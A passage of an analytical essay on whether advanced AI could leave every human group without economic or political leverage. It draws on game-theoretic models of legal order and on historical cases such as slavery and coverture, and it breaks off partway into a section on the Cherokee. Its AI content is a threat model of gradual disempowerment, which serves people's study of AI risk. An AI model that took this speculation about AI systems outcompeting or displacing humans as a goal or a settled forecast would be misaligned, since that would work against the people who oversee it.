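# How advanced AI could make human disempowerment a general rather than a local condition

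## What it means to lack power under a working legal order

Many people have lived without economic or political power in countries whose courts worked well for others. Under the common law, a wife in early Victorian England could own no property apart from her husband, and she could not vote to change this. Yet merchants had good reason to trust English courts, which enforced contracts and settled titles to land. A pensioner who retires abroad today also has little influence over his new country, because no employer there needs his work and foreigners can seldom vote in national elections. But his house and savings are safe, since the courts protect them as they do the property of locals. The wife fared much worse than the pensioner, but neither case led other people to conclude that the law was failing.

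Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) raises the question of whether everybody could end up in one of these two positions, and if so, which. If machines did nearly all the work, and much of the planning and governing, nobody might need anything that people could give or withhold. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Prefer Law To Values*, expected something like the pensioner's life. He compared living among robots vastly more capable than people to choosing a nation in which to retire. Retirees have few skills to offer, he reasoned, so they mainly want neighbours who obey the law and leave their property alone (passage reprinted by the Foresight Institute in *Overcoming Bias: Prefer Law To Values*). Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) were much less hopeful. They argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose so much influence over the economy, culture and the state that they might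 be unable even to keep themselves alive.

History has examples of both outcomes, but in all of them some humans still held power, which might not be true with advanced AI. Whether the examples tell us anything about AI depends on how much that difference matters, and we can't judge that until we define the terms more carefully.

### Leverage, disempowerment and legal order

Leverage is the ability to make others take your interests into account because they need something you can give or withhold. A nurse has some leverage over a hospital because she can resign. A taxpayer has some over a treasury, and a soldier has some over a general. Leverage is different from affection or pity. A family may take good care of a grandfather who has nothing left to give or withhold.

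Disempowerment is the loss or lasting lack of leverage over the economy and the state. Kulveit and colleagues use a somewhat wider notion, under which disempowered people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". The difference matters for the pensioner because he does command resources. He can spend his savings, which gives shopkeepers a reason to please him. But he can spend them only as long as other people enforce his ownership, and he can't make those people do so. For most purposes, he therefore counts as disempowered.

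Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this condition. One is relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence falls, though they may still live well. In the economy, people might stay rich through shares, state payments or a basic income while the labour share (the part of national income that goes to people for their work) shrank towards zero. In politics, elections might continue, crime might fall and public services might improve, although citizens could no longer steer the government. Their cultural example is many Indigenous peoples in North America today. Artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, and the tribes have closer ties with one another, yet their cultures remain marginal within the states around them.

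Absolute disempowerment is a loss of influence so great that people cannot meet their basic needs or secure basic freedoms. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that keeps growing while AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so that necessities become unaffordable. They also describe a state that treats its citizens as a nuisance or a danger to be managed.

Kulveit and colleagues think relative disempowerment is bad in itself, because humanity would lose the ability to direct resources towards ends of its own choosing even if nobody's living standards fell. A reader who cares only about living standards may disagree, but still has a reason to worry, because people who had lost their leverage could do little to stop relative disempowerment from becoming absolute.

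The remaining term, legal order, means a system of shared rules that most participants expect others to keep and someone to enforce. The definition draws on *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014), which describes legal order as an equilibrium, a stable pattern of conduct that each person has reason to follow as long as the others do. The pattern is a legal one because some identifiable person or body, such as a court, declares which acts are wrongs in a public, stable and impartial way. On this account, law consists of that pattern rather than a police force or a statute book. Ancient Athens had a legal order to a significant degree, although it had no specialised enforcement agency.

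A legal order can work, in the sense that its participants rely on it, and still be unjust. Those participants need not include everyone who lives under its rules. A Victorian wife lived under English property law, but landowners' and merchants' confidence in that law did not depend on her.

### Poverty, oppression and the loss of skill

Disempowerment is different from poverty, the misfortune people most often confuse it with. A dock worker in a busy port may be poor and still have considerable leverage, because ships cannot unload if she and her colleagues stay at home. The retired foreigner may be rich and have almost none. A whole population can be partly in his position. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, so they need little tax from their people and can use the money to keep important groups loyal.

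Oppression is ill-treatment by those who hold power. It often accompanies disempowerment, but either can occur alone. A government may imprison the leaders of a strike because it fears the strikers' leverage. A well-kept pensioner suffers no ill-treatment, but he has no leverage over the people who treat him well if they change their minds.

A more recent worry is that people who rely on AI for writing, diagnosis or decisions will lose skill or judgement. This is a change in a person's abilities, while leverage is a relation between that person and others. A translator may keep all her skill but lose her leverage because her customers now use a machine, while a doctor who has lost much of his skill at reading scans may keep his leverage as long as the law requires his signature. The two losses can reinforce each other. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to spend less on training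 people for tasks that machines seem likely to take over, which would make the takeover easier. But maintaining people's skills would not, on its own, give anyone a reason to need them.

### Two ways of posing no threat to the law

If historians and economists say that a powerless group posed no threat to the legal order, they may mean that it lacked the numbers, money, arms or organisation to upset the rules. Or they may mean that its exclusion was harmless to everyone else, because people protected by the law did not take it as a sign that they might lose their own rights next.

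A group can fit one of these descriptions but not the other. Slaveholders in the American South feared revolt, so they did not see enslaved people as harmless, but they did not generally think slavery weakened their title to their own farms. Foreign pensioners, by contrast, could not threaten anyone, but if the government seized their savings, other savers might well worry about their own.

Some hopes for human safety rest on that second reaction. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive proposes giving AI systems property so that they have something to lose by rebelling. He argues that violent expropriation, the seizure of property without consent or fair payment, is unattractive even where it would be easy, because everyone fears being next once it becomes normal. Under this precedent argument, the strong spare the property of the weak because taking it would make their own less secure.

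Hadfield and Weingast's model gives a reason to doubt that the fear always arises. In it, a legal order holds only if its rules serve everyone whose cooperation is essential to enforcement. They add in a footnote that the rules need not protect anyone else's interests. If that is right, people inside the order can see a group whose help they do not need being excluded without concluding that they are at risk themselves, provided it is clear enough who belongs to that group. For example, the fact that a merchant's wife could not own property gave him no reason to fear losing his warehouse.

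In a world of very capable AI, humans without leverage would presumably be harmless, but that alone would not protect them. Their safety would depend on whether those with power saw taking humans' property as a danger to themselves.

### Three meanings of "general"

The word "general" is similarly ambiguous. General disempowerment by AI may mean that most people would lack power. It may mean that every human group would lack it, including the officials, military commanders, investors and company owners who have it today. Or it may mean that the powerless would have no powerful outsider left to appeal to.

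Disempowerment is general, in the strict sense, when no human group has leverage. It is local when one group lacks leverage but other human groups within reach still have it. Whether a powerless group has an outsider to turn to is a separate question. If a small ruling class controlled every AI system under a single world government, the rest of humanity would have nobody to turn to, even though one human group would still have power. And if every human group had lost its leverage, some AI systems might still side with people against other AI systems.

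Outsiders have mattered a great deal. Data by the political scientist Svend-Erik Skaaning and colleagues, which The Hindu charted, show that universal suffrage hardly existed anywhere, for men or women, until the mid-nineteenth century. In 1893, a New Zealand parliament elected only by men extended the vote to women. The women who campaigned for this could try to persuade voters even though they could not vote themselves.

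Most people have lacked political power before. Britain had one of the less restrictive systems of its time. According to the Open University's *Parliamentary reform*, the Reform Act of 1832 raised the electorate of England and Wales from around 366,000 to around 650,000, or about 18% of adult men. In *How many people could vote in the UK* (2026), the historian Martin Spychal calculates the figures for the 1847 general election. Women and people under 21, together about 75% of the population, had no vote. At most 16.6% of adult men in the United Kingdom were registered, ranging from 20.8% in England to 7.5% in Ireland. In the Irish county of Mayo, it was at most one man in fifty. Since adult men were about a quarter of the population, the UK figure implies that about 4% of all people could vote. The true share was slightly lower because some men could vote in several constituencies.

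Worldwide figures go back further. Our World in Data provides them in two companion articles, *200 years ago, everyone lacked democratic rights* (2021) and *The world has recently become less democratic* (2022), both since updated. The articles combine population estimates with a classification of political systems based on data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project in Gothenburg. The following totals count everyone living in countries classified as "electoral" or "liberal" democracies.

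| Year | People living in democracies |
|---|---|
| 1800 | none |
| 1900 | about 55 million |
| 1950 | about 430 million |
| late 1990s | about 3 billion |
| 2016 | about 3.9 billion |
| 2025 | about 2.2 billion |

In 1900 three out of four people lived in closed autocracies, where citizens could choose neither the government nor the legislature in multi-party elections. By this count the world has had a democratic majority, or nearly one, for only about two decades. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of people living in autocracies at 50% in 2005 and 74% at the end of 2025, when 7% lived in liberal democracies, which add strong courts and civil liberties to free elections.

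The recent fall depends partly on how India is classified. V-Dem classifies India, with its 1.4 billion people, as an autocracy from 2017, while the Lexical Index still classifies it as a democracy. Counting India as a democracy would lower the autocratic share from 74% to about 56%, which is still a majority.

For earlier periods, the totals instead overstate how many people had political power, because they count whole populations. Our World in Data notes that Switzerland has been classified as a liberal democracy since 1849, although women there could not vote until 1971. Even direct counts of people with the right to vote can be too high. The V-Dem measure that underlies Our World in Data's *Share of population with suffrage* (2026) records who may vote by law and does not account for obstacles in practice.

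People without political rights can still have leverage. Most of the British population had no vote in 1832, but crowds could still make the country hard to govern. The House of Lords blocked the Reform Bill until riots had broken out in several cities, and the Open University account describes the Lords' eventual consent as coming amid growing unrest. Autocrats have also needed people to farm, pay taxes and serve in the army, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states have had to staff their security forces with human beings. The long-run data thus show that most people have often lacked formal political power, but not that they have ever been as dispensable as AI might make them.

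Still, legal orders have survived while excluding majorities from power, so if AI left most people without a say, much of the world would already have known that condition. If AI threatens something unprecedented, it must be because today's elites would lose their power too, or because nobody with power would be left to hear an appeal.

### Human-level and superhuman AI

The extent of the loss would depend on how capable the AI systems are. Human-level AI can do nearly all work about as well as people can. Superhuman AI can do nearly all work, including planning and coordination, far better than any person. Both definitions concern work rather than consciousness or personality because most people's leverage comes from their work. Hanson makes a similar distinction. He expects people to deal with robots as productive partners while robots are not vastly more capable than humans, and he applies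 his comparison with retirement only to the later era, when they are.

Whether AI is human-level or superhuman affects who would lose power. A ruler with human-level AI might replace his clerks and soldiers and still understand the orders he gave. With superhuman AI, he might approve plans he could not follow, based on advice he could not check. Human-level AI therefore mainly threatens the leverage of workers, soldiers and taxpayers, while superhuman AI could also weaken that of owners and rulers.

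In October 2026, AI systems are below both levels, though they are closer in some kinds of work than in others. They do much of the work people do at a screen, especially programming, and do some of it better than specialists. They do far less manual work, and people still set most of the goals. Earlier waves of automation had not removed the need for human work either. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025, labour's share of US output had stayed near 60% for over a century.

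## How a legal order can protect some groups and exclude others

The precedent argument relies on people defending someone else's property to keep their own safe. But resisting a ruler is dangerous, and people may prefer to stay quiet while he robs somebody else. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997), which predates Weingast's work with Hadfield, models this choice and explains how a ruler can keep taking from one group while another group's rights stay secure. A small change to the model also shows when he could take from everyone.

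### A ruler and two groups

The model has a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler can respect both groups' rights, take from one group or take from both. Each group then either challenges him or stands aside. A group loses something by challenging him, and a challenge succeeds only if both groups join, so the ruler stays in power as long as at least one group stands aside.

Suppose two groups each start with 8, and the ruler can take 3 from a group. A group that challenges him loses 1 whether or not the challenge succeeds. If both groups challenge him, he falls and neither loses the 3.

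| What the ruler does | Who challenges him | Group A ends with | Group B ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes from A | nobody | 5 | 8 |
| Takes from A | A alone | 4 | 8 |
| Takes from A | B alone | 5 | 7 |
| Takes from A | both | 7 | 7 |
| Takes from both | nobody | 5 | 5 |
| Takes from both | A alone | 4 | 5 |
| Takes from both | both | 7 | 7 |

Suppose the ruler takes only from group A. Group B ends with 8 if it stands aside and 7 if it helps A challenge the ruler, because a challenge would use up 1 and B has no losses to recover. B therefore stands aside whatever it expects A to do. A can predict this, and since challenging alone would leave it with 4 instead of 5, it gives in. The ruler gains 3 and keeps B's support.

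Taking from both groups is riskier for him. Each group would now rather join a successful challenge and keep 7 than give in and keep 5. But a group that challenges alone keeps only 4, so with these numbers it should challenge only if it thinks the chance of the other joining is above one third. If both groups are that confident, they will challenge and win, and if both are less confident, they will give in, so their beliefs about each other prove correct either way.

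If the ruler and the groups interact only once, he will take from one group, or from both if they distrust each other. He has no reason to respect everyone's rights, because he can always take from one group safely.

More patterns can last if the ruler and the two groups deal with each other repeatedly. Each group may come to expect the other's help whenever the ruler takes from it, so he leaves both alone. The groups may never learn to trust each other, so he takes from both year after year. Or he may take from A every year with B's support. A would find this arrangement very hard to escape, because it can't win alone and B has no grievance.

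Weingast concludes that limits on rulers last only if observing them is in the rulers' own interest. A constitution can help by stating in advance which acts should lead both groups to resist. He applied the model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. Charles II had moved against the Whigs with Tory support, but his successor, James II, turned on the Tories as well, and leading men of both parties united against him. Weingast returned to the case in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (2005) and observed that constitutions often come out of crises. That fits the model, since a ruler who attacks both groups at once gives them a common grievance.

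### The fear of being next

B might help A out of concern for its own future. Suppose there will be one more round, and B cares about a loss then as much as a loss now. B loses 1 by helping now, but standing aside may raise the chance that the ruler takes 3 from B in the next round. B should help if the added chance is above one third, because three times that chance is then more than 1.

In the first case, the groups are two neighbouring villages, and the ruler tosses a coin each time to pick his victim. If a joint challenge would remove him and end the danger, standing aside raises B's risk from zero to one half. B's expected loss from standing aside is 1.5, which is more than what it would lose by helping, so B helps.

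Now imagine that A's members speak a different language from B's, and that the ruler has only ever robbed speakers of A's language. B might put its added risk at one in ten. Its expected loss is then only 0.3, so it does not intervene. Religion, sex, nationality or birth would work equally well for the ruler, as long as everyone can tell who belongs to which group and few people can end up in the other one. B can then regard the taking as something that happens to people like A.

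The spared group, B, is harder to reassure when the future is longer. If there were ten more rounds, with the same added risk of being next in each, B should help A once that risk exceeded one in thirty. Over a long period, the line has to be very reliable before B can safely ignore what happens on the other side. The ruler can also pay B to stand aside. If he gives B 1 of the 3 he takes from A, B has 9 by standing aside and 7 by helping. With one further round, B would then help only if the added risk of being next were above two thirds.

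B also has to ask why the ruler would keep sparing it. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) treats leaders' temptation to deny costly debts to past supporters as a central problem of politics. In Weingast's model, the ruler does not rob B as well as A because the two might then combine against him. But he could spare A and rob B instead, and A would then have no more reason to help B than B once had to help A. B's security therefore depends on whatever makes it the more useful ally, such as its money, weapons or numbers.

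### When even a united challenge fails

With one assumption changed, the ruler survives even if both groups challenge him. When he takes from both, each group keeps 5 if it gives in and 4 if it resists, whatever the other does. So neither resists, and the ruler can take 3 from each.

B no longer has a reason to help A out of fear of being next, because helping can't make B any safer. The distinction between the groups also stops protecting B. The ruler might still respect it out of habit or affection, but he would lose nothing by ignoring it.

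In the original model, disempowerment is local. A lacks leverage because the ruler has B's support, and B has leverage because the ruler can't do without that support. In the altered model, disempowerment is general because neither group has anything the ruler needs. If the ruler is human, however, at least one person still has power, so disempowerment is strictly general only if no human fills that role. The altered model shows that the ruler could take everything from everyone, but how much he took would depend on his own wishes.

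The groups can lose their leverage well before the ruler becomes invincible. Suppose a united challenge sometimes succeeds, and a failed one leaves each group with 4. If the ruler takes from both groups in a single round, resisting is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above one third. If he also took another 2 from each group after a failed challenge, the chance would have to exceed three fifths, so two groups with an even chance of overthrowing him would give in.

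### Whose help the law needs

In Weingast's model the danger comes from the ruler, but much of the law deals with private people who cheat one another. Hadfield and Weingast asked how such law could work without a central enforcer. In their model, two buyers deal repeatedly with one seller, who can gain by breaking a contract. A buyer can punish him only by refusing to deal with him in the next period, and only a boycott by both buyers is enough to deter him.

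Each buyer has her own idea of what counts as a breach. If the seller delivers late because of a storm, one buyer may think he has broken the contract and the other may not. Neither wants to boycott alone, so they need an authority whose rulings both know and follow, and each must know that the other follows them. This could be a court, or an official like the Law Speaker of medieval Iceland.

A boycott also hurts the buyers, so each must be willing to accept a loss to punish wrongs that she did not suffer. She will do so only if the rules forbid the wrongs she cares about often enough to make her better off than she would be with no legal order. She must also be able to predict future rulings and trust that the other buyer predicts the same ones. Hadfield and Weingast derive many features of the rule of law from these conditions, including public and stable rules, impartial reasoning and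 a chance for people to present their own evidence. On their account, a legal order needs these features because it relies on many people to enforce it.

Deterring the seller takes both buyers in this model, so the rules can't leave either of them out. But if there were three buyers and any two could deter the seller, two of them could maintain an order that protected themselves and gave the third no remedy. They would lose nothing by excluding the third as long as they could rely on each other. Hadfield and Weingast's footnote allows this kind of exclusion.

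The third buyer is in one respect worse off than group A in Weingast's model. By not defending A, group B may lose an ally it would need if the ruler ever attacked both groups, whereas the two buyers who exclude the third lose nothing they need.

Who counts as essential depends on how people enforce the law. Among medieval merchants, the essential people might be the members of a guild or the traders at a fair. In a modern state, they include many taxpayers, jurors and witnesses, as well as officials who could refuse orders. Hadfield and Weingast believe that central coercion alone can't stabilise a robust legal order without widespread voluntary support. But they accept that a government able to enforce any rule it liked could do without generality, impartiality and the other features. No government has had that ability so far, because governments have relied on human enforcers who needed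 other people's cooperation.

### When elites accept equal law

*A Theory of Equality Before the Law* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2020) explains why an elite that stands above the law might agree to obey it, even without a revolt or a change of heart.

In their model, everyone decides how much effort to make for the common benefit. Effort can mean work, investment or military service, or simply refraining from theft. Anyone who makes too little loses the benefit of other people's cooperation. The state also punishes ordinary people who fall short, but it may exempt the elite. The most effort that each side can be induced to make is:

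ordinary person's effort = δB + g

elite member's effort = δB + ρg

Here B is what each person gains from everyone's cooperation, δ (between 0 and 1) is the weight people give to the future, g is the severity of the state's punishments, and ρ is how far the elite is subject to them. When ρ is 0, the elite is above the law, and when ρ is 1, the law treats everyone alike.

Exemption allows members of the elite to do less, but it also prevents them from credibly promising to do more. If they accept punishment, others can count on their extra effort. Cooperation then becomes more valuable to everyone, and ordinary people work harder for fear of losing it. Suppose members of the elite are already doing as much as they can credibly promise while exempt. They gain by accepting at least some equality if:

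α × (value of extra elite effort) + δ(1 − α) × (value of extra ordinary effort) > 1

In this condition, α is the elite's share of the population, and 1 is the cost of a unit of effort. The first term is the benefit that members of the elite get from one another's extra effort. The second is the benefit they get from the extra effort that this leads everyone else to make.

Suppose the elite is a fifth of the population and δ is 0.9. If an extra unit of effort is worth 1.5 from the elite and 1 from an ordinary person, the sum is 0.30 + 0.72 = 1.02, so the elite accepts some equality. If harsher punishment already makes ordinary people work so hard that another unit from them is worth only 0.8, the sum falls to about 0.88 and the elite stays above the law.

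Acemoglu and Wolitzky's main result, which follows the same logic, is that an elite accepts less equality the more severely it can punish ordinary people. It accepts more equality when ordinary people gain political power or when their extra effort becomes more valuable, for example when a country has to arm itself quickly. General prosperity does not necessarily have this effect, because it also makes the elite's privileges more comfortable.

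Acemoglu and Wolitzky illustrate the theory with several historical cases. In Athens, Solon abolished debt bondage and made it easier for citizens to use the courts after he took office in 594 BC. In nineteenth-century Japan, the Meiji reformers disarmed the samurai and set up a professional police force, although they faced no serious threat from below. Acemoglu and Wolitzky attribute the Meiji reforms to the demands of national defence and modernisation. These cases show that the theory can make sense of known reforms, but they do not test it, because they were chosen as illustrations.

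The theory also depends on ordinary people being useful. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that the benefits of the first unit of anyone's effort outweigh the burden of making it. If that stopped being true of ordinary people, say because machines did their work better, the second term in the condition would shrink towards zero. Members of the elite might still submit to common rules in order to rely on one another, but they would have much less reason to do so, because ordinary people's work would no longer give them one.

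The model also simplifies the state, which hands out punishments but has no interests of its own. Ertürk (2019), in *Elite Collective Agency and the State*, points out that elites need the state to discipline members who break ranks, while also having to deter it from abusing its power over them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky recognise that someone must keep the police and courts impartial, but they leave open how to do this for later work.

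### Is unequal law less stable?

If a legal order needs only some people's support, it could in principle exclude the rest indefinitely. *The logic of commitment*, a chapter on the rule of law, argues instead that the rule of law should tend to last longer when the law is more equal, and that a wide range of political institutions can then sustain it. The two-group example shows why this might be true. B saves 1 by standing aside, but if the ruler later turns on B, B will need help from people who remember being abandoned. A law that protected both groups would give both a reason to defend it.

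The chapter also tests its reasoning in a computer simulation. The simulation can show whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold in real societies.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky write that almost all known societies with political hierarchies have had laws that favoured an elite. For centuries, medieval Europe had different laws for lords, free men and serfs, so unequal law can be durable. Equal law might still be more durable once people have it, and may have been rare only because it was hard to establish. To find out, we would need to compare how long more and less equal legal orders lasted under similar conditions.

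England after 1688 partly supports the thesis. Hadfield and Weingast cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that the Glorious Revolution made the legal order more stable by protecting a wide array of groups. Yet that order still excluded early Victorian wives. The English case therefore suggests that law becomes more stable when it includes groups that could otherwise upset it, but gives little reason to think that including the powerless has the same effect.

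If so, equal law has less of an advantage when fewer groups matter. Rulers and elites have a practical reason to protect people whose help they may need one day, and that reason weakens as they become less likely to need it.

### Moral belief and family ties

The people in these models care only about their own gains. Hadfield and Weingast made this choice because they wanted to explain legal order without assuming that people are naturally inclined to obey rules. They also review evidence of other motives, including experiments in which people gave up some of their own money to punish unfair behaviour, and studies in which people were more likely to obey rules they believed treated them fairly.

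Such motives could change the outcome of the two-group example. If B would give up more than 1 to avoid standing by while A is robbed, it will help A even if it has nothing to fear for itself. Family ties can have a similar effect. The men who gave women the vote in New Zealand had wives, mothers and daughters among the women who gained it. In the example, suppose A is already resisting and B's help would raise what A keeps from 4 to 7. B will then help if it cares about a gain to A more than a third as much as an equal gain to itself.

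English law denied wives their property for centuries, even though husbands had family ties to them. Moral belief can make exclusion firmer, since people who think outsiders are inferior or dangerous may accept a loss to keep them out.

The models also simplify by treating each group as one person, although it is often hard for thousands of people to act together. They leave out emigration and foreign allies, either of which might help a group that could not protect itself.

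In all these cases, though, sympathy helps the weak only if it leads someone who can affect the result to act. If even a united challenge would fail, B cannot help A however much it cares, and both groups would have to rely on the ruler's conscience.

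## Groups without power that the law dispossessed

The two-group model, in which a ruler robs one group while the group he spares stands aside, has many real counterparts. American slaveholders, English husbands, settlers in Georgia and foreign investors in Dubai have all relied on courts that gave far less protection to the people living alongside them. In each case, the group in which the law placed people largely determined whether they had reason to worry.

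### Slavery in the United States

Under chattel slavery, a person was legally the movable property of an owner, who could sell her, mortgage her or leave her to his heirs. The United States census counted about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790 and 3.95 million in 1860, when they made up one in eight of the population and outnumbered free people in South Carolina and Mississippi. The law took almost everything from them, including their wages and their rights to marry and to testify against white people. Their children belonged to the mother's owner.

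White Americans' property nevertheless stayed secure. Lenders accepted enslaved people as collateral, and economic historians commonly estimate their total market value in 1860 at about $3 billion, more than that of the country's railways and factories combined. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the Supreme Court used the protection of property to defend slavery. It ruled that Black Americans could not be citizens and that Congress could not ban slavery from the western territories, because a ban would deprive slaveholders of their property without due process of law.

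Race and the mother's status determined who could be enslaved. A white farmer could be almost certain that neither he nor his children would ever become slaves, but the roughly 488,000 free Black Americans of 1860 could not. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, an alleged runaway could not testify, and the federal commissioner who heard the case received $10 for handing her over and $5 for releasing her. The fear of being enslaved next therefore arose among the people most at risk, and many free Black Northerners worked for abolition.

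Enslaved people had some leverage because their owners needed their work. They could work slowly, damage tools or run away. Owners responded mostly with violence, but *The Gains from Self-Ownership and the Expansion of Women's Rights* (Geddes and Lueck, 2001) cites the economist Yoram Barzel, who found that owners gave enslaved people some rights where control was costly and incentives worked better. Open revolt usually made things worse. After Nat Turner led a rebellion in Virginia in 1831 that killed about 55 white people, the state legislature debated gradual emancipation, rejected it and tightened its laws on both enslaved and free Black people.

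Slavery ended only after white Americans went to war with one another. The Union needed soldiers, and about 180,000 Black men joined its army, many after escaping their owners. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in December 1865.

Abolition was also an enormous expropriation of slaveholders. Apart from a small compensation scheme in Washington, D.C., the federal government paid them nothing, and the Fourteenth Amendment forbade any later payment. The same section of the amendment put the federal government's own debt beyond question, so holders of Union bonds could see that their claims were safe. Northern investors went on to finance a railway boom, although on the precedent argument abolition should have alarmed the owners of other kinds of property. The South's economy suffered badly, but the war had also wrecked much of it, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from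 owners' fear for their property.

### Coverture

Coverture was the common-law rule that merged a wife's legal rights into her husband's and left him to exercise both. Before 1830, a wife in England or the United States could not own property, make contracts, keep her earnings, claim custody of her children or obtain a divorce, according to *Women's Liberation* (Doepke and Tertilt, 2009). *Women's Liberation as a Financial Innovation* (Hazan, Weiss and Zoabi, 2019) qualifies the point about property. A bride's money, shares, furniture and livestock became her husband's outright, but her land and buildings stayed in her name. He managed them and kept the income, but could not sell them without her consent.

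The rule affected about half of all married people, as the MP Russell Gurney told the House of Commons in 1870. Yet other people's property was secure enough for London to become the world's leading financial centre while coverture was in force.

A single woman could own land, make a will and sign contracts almost as a man could. She lost those rights when she married and regained them if she was widowed. The line between wives and everyone else was easy to see, as race was, but most women crossed it at some point, and nearly every family had members on both sides. A man could be sure that he would never become a wife, but his daughter might become one.

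The law also had exceptions, mostly where enforcing it would have cost husbands money. Geddes and Lueck list several. Some American colonies allowed sailors' wives to run businesses while their husbands were at sea. A married woman could trade in her own name if her husband agreed, and a couple could sign a marriage settlement that left her in control of some property. The historian Marylynn Salmon studied 638 settlements made in South Carolina between 1785 and 1830 and found that wealthy and upper-middle-class families used them disproportionately. The property they protected often consisted of slaves, whom the law had also dispossessed.

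Wives had a little leverage. A husband could not fully supervise household work, and he needed his wife's signature to sell her land. Before the wedding, a woman could refuse to marry him or insist on a settlement, although the settlement also required his consent. Marriage may have looked less attractive once women could own property without such bargaining. *Empowered Mothers, Empowered Generations* (Arenas-Arroyo and Wurm, 2025) found that Americans who grew up under the reformed laws were less likely to marry, and that the effect was stronger among women.

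Reform was piecemeal. In England, Parliament let separated mothers seek custody of young children in 1839, opened secular divorce to both sexes in 1857 and passed Married Women's Property Acts in 1870, 1874 and 1882. In the United States, Geddes and Lueck counted the states that gave wives control of both their property and their earnings. The count rose from none of 27 states in 1840 to 30 of 38 in 1880 and 45 of 48 in 1920.

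Some of the early American acts achieved very little. In New York, according to slides by Hazan, Weiss and Zoabi (2018), an act of 1848 took away a husband's power to dispose of his wife's property. But a state court found in 1854 that the legislature had not given the power to dispose of her movable property to anyone else, including her. Wives obtained that power only in 1860.

### Why men gave wives property rights

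Almost every American state adopted these reforms before women could vote, and the political scientist Sara Chatfield found that male legislators, judges and constitutional convention delegates largely drove them. If the reforms merely moved resources from husbands to wives, men should have voted against them. Tertilt, Doepke and colleagues conclude in *The Economics of Women's Rights* (2022) that men must have had some other interest in the outcome.

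In Doepke and Tertilt's model, that interest comes from men's concern for their children. A man would like his own wife to have no rights, but he has two reasons to want rights for other men's wives. His daughters will be other men's wives, and he wants them to have some bargaining power in their marriages. He also wants his children to marry educated people. Doepke and Tertilt assume that mothers care more about children's welfare than fathers do, so children get more schooling in households where mothers have a say. A father can pay for his own children's schooling, but the schooling of their future spouses depends on other families.

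Since the law has to treat all wives alike, he must weigh these benefits against what he would lose at home. In a simplified form of the reasoning, he supports reform if:

γ × (gain to his children) > (loss in his own marriage)

Here γ is the weight he gives to his children's welfare. Suppose he would lose 3 from reform and γ is 0.5. If schooling matters little, reform might be worth 4 to his children, which counts as only 2 for him, so he opposes it. If industry makes schooling more valuable and the gain rises to 8, it counts as 4 and he votes for reform, even though women's own power has not changed.

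The timing fits. In the United States, the average number of children per woman fell from almost seven in 1800 to about 3.5 in 1900, while primary school enrolment rose from under half of children in 1840 to nearly all. In England, school attendance among children aged five to fourteen rose from under 10% in 1850 to about 70% by the end of the century. Public argument also shifted towards children. Among articles in the London *Times* that mentioned women's rights, the share that also mentioned education rose from 23% in 1840–1869 to 41% in 1870–1899. A New York merchant told a parliamentary committee in 1868 that mothers there had almost universally sent their children to school since the law changed.

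But many things changed in those decades. Doepke and Tertilt also advise caution about the newspaper counts, since an article may mention education without making any argument about it. They note that reform affects every marriage in their model, whereas politicians of the time often thought it would matter only to a few women with irresponsible husbands.

Geddes and Lueck put more weight on family income. Under coverture a wife had little reason to acquire skills or look after property, because her husband owned the proceeds. As cities grew and skilled work paid better, families lost more income this way, so husbands could gain from giving wives control of their own earnings. Geddes and Lueck tested this idea with census data on 48 states from 1850 to 1920. States with more people in large cities, more wealth per head and more girls in school were more likely to have both kinds of act. A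 state at the average on all three measures had about a 75% chance of having both, compared with between 12% and 20% for a state one standard deviation below average on all three.

These results can't show which explanation is right, because cities and girls' schooling matter in both. Other evidence counts against the income explanation. Only 5% of married American women were in the labour force as late as 1920. Doepke and Tertilt cite research that found more women at work in the states without the acts. They also cite a study by the economist Raquel Fernández, in which household wealth no longer had a statistically significant effect on reform once she accounted for birth rates.

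Under coverture, a father who wanted to leave his daughter something secure had good reason to buy land, because her husband would own any shares or bank deposits outright. Families should therefore have moved money into banks when states changed the law. Hazan and colleagues tested this by comparing households in the states that granted rights between 1860 and 1870 with households elsewhere, including those just across a state border. Reform raised the share of wealth families held in movable property by 1.0 to 6.3 percentage points. A summary on VoxEU reports that interest rates fell by about 0.8 percentage points, when the average rate was 8%.

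In the slides, a randomisation test gave stronger evidence for the fall in interest rates (p = 0.004) than for the faster growth of deposits (p = 0.06) and loans (p = 0.12). The share of men working outside farming rose by about 3 percentage points with reform and by about 7 after three decades, but near state borders most of that gain had disappeared after two decades. In England, *Property Rights and Financial Access* (Tak, 2025) also found that savings accounts increased after the 1870 Act where there were more married women.

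So coverture had probably been costing men money for a long time. Tertilt and colleagues take this research to mean that men changed the law for that reason. But according to the slides, Hazan and colleagues found no record in the House of Commons that reformers wanted to correct the distortion, which casts doubt on that reading. The exclusion of wives could therefore harm the economy for generations without anybody treating it as a danger to property.

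Women also campaigned for the reforms. *A Radical Demand Effect* (2015) found that their collective activism played an important part in winning the American acts, and Geddes and Lueck found that states with older suffrage organisations were more likely to have passed them. But the women had to persuade the men who held power. Tertilt and colleagues suggest that those men may have listened because men are the fathers, husbands and sons of women, whereas many people never meet members of other groups whose rights are in question.

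Kinship did not always protect people, though. Many slaveholders had children with the women they owned, and the law made those children slaves. A father's concern helped daughters he recognised as family and expected to inherit from him.

### Cherokee removal and allotment

The Cherokee had more legal protection on paper than slaves or wives. In a 1791 treaty, the United States guaranteed them all the land they had not given up. By the late 1820s they had a written constitution, courts and a newspaper in their own language. An 1835 census counted about 16,500 Cherokee in the East, who held nearly 1,600 Black people as slaves.

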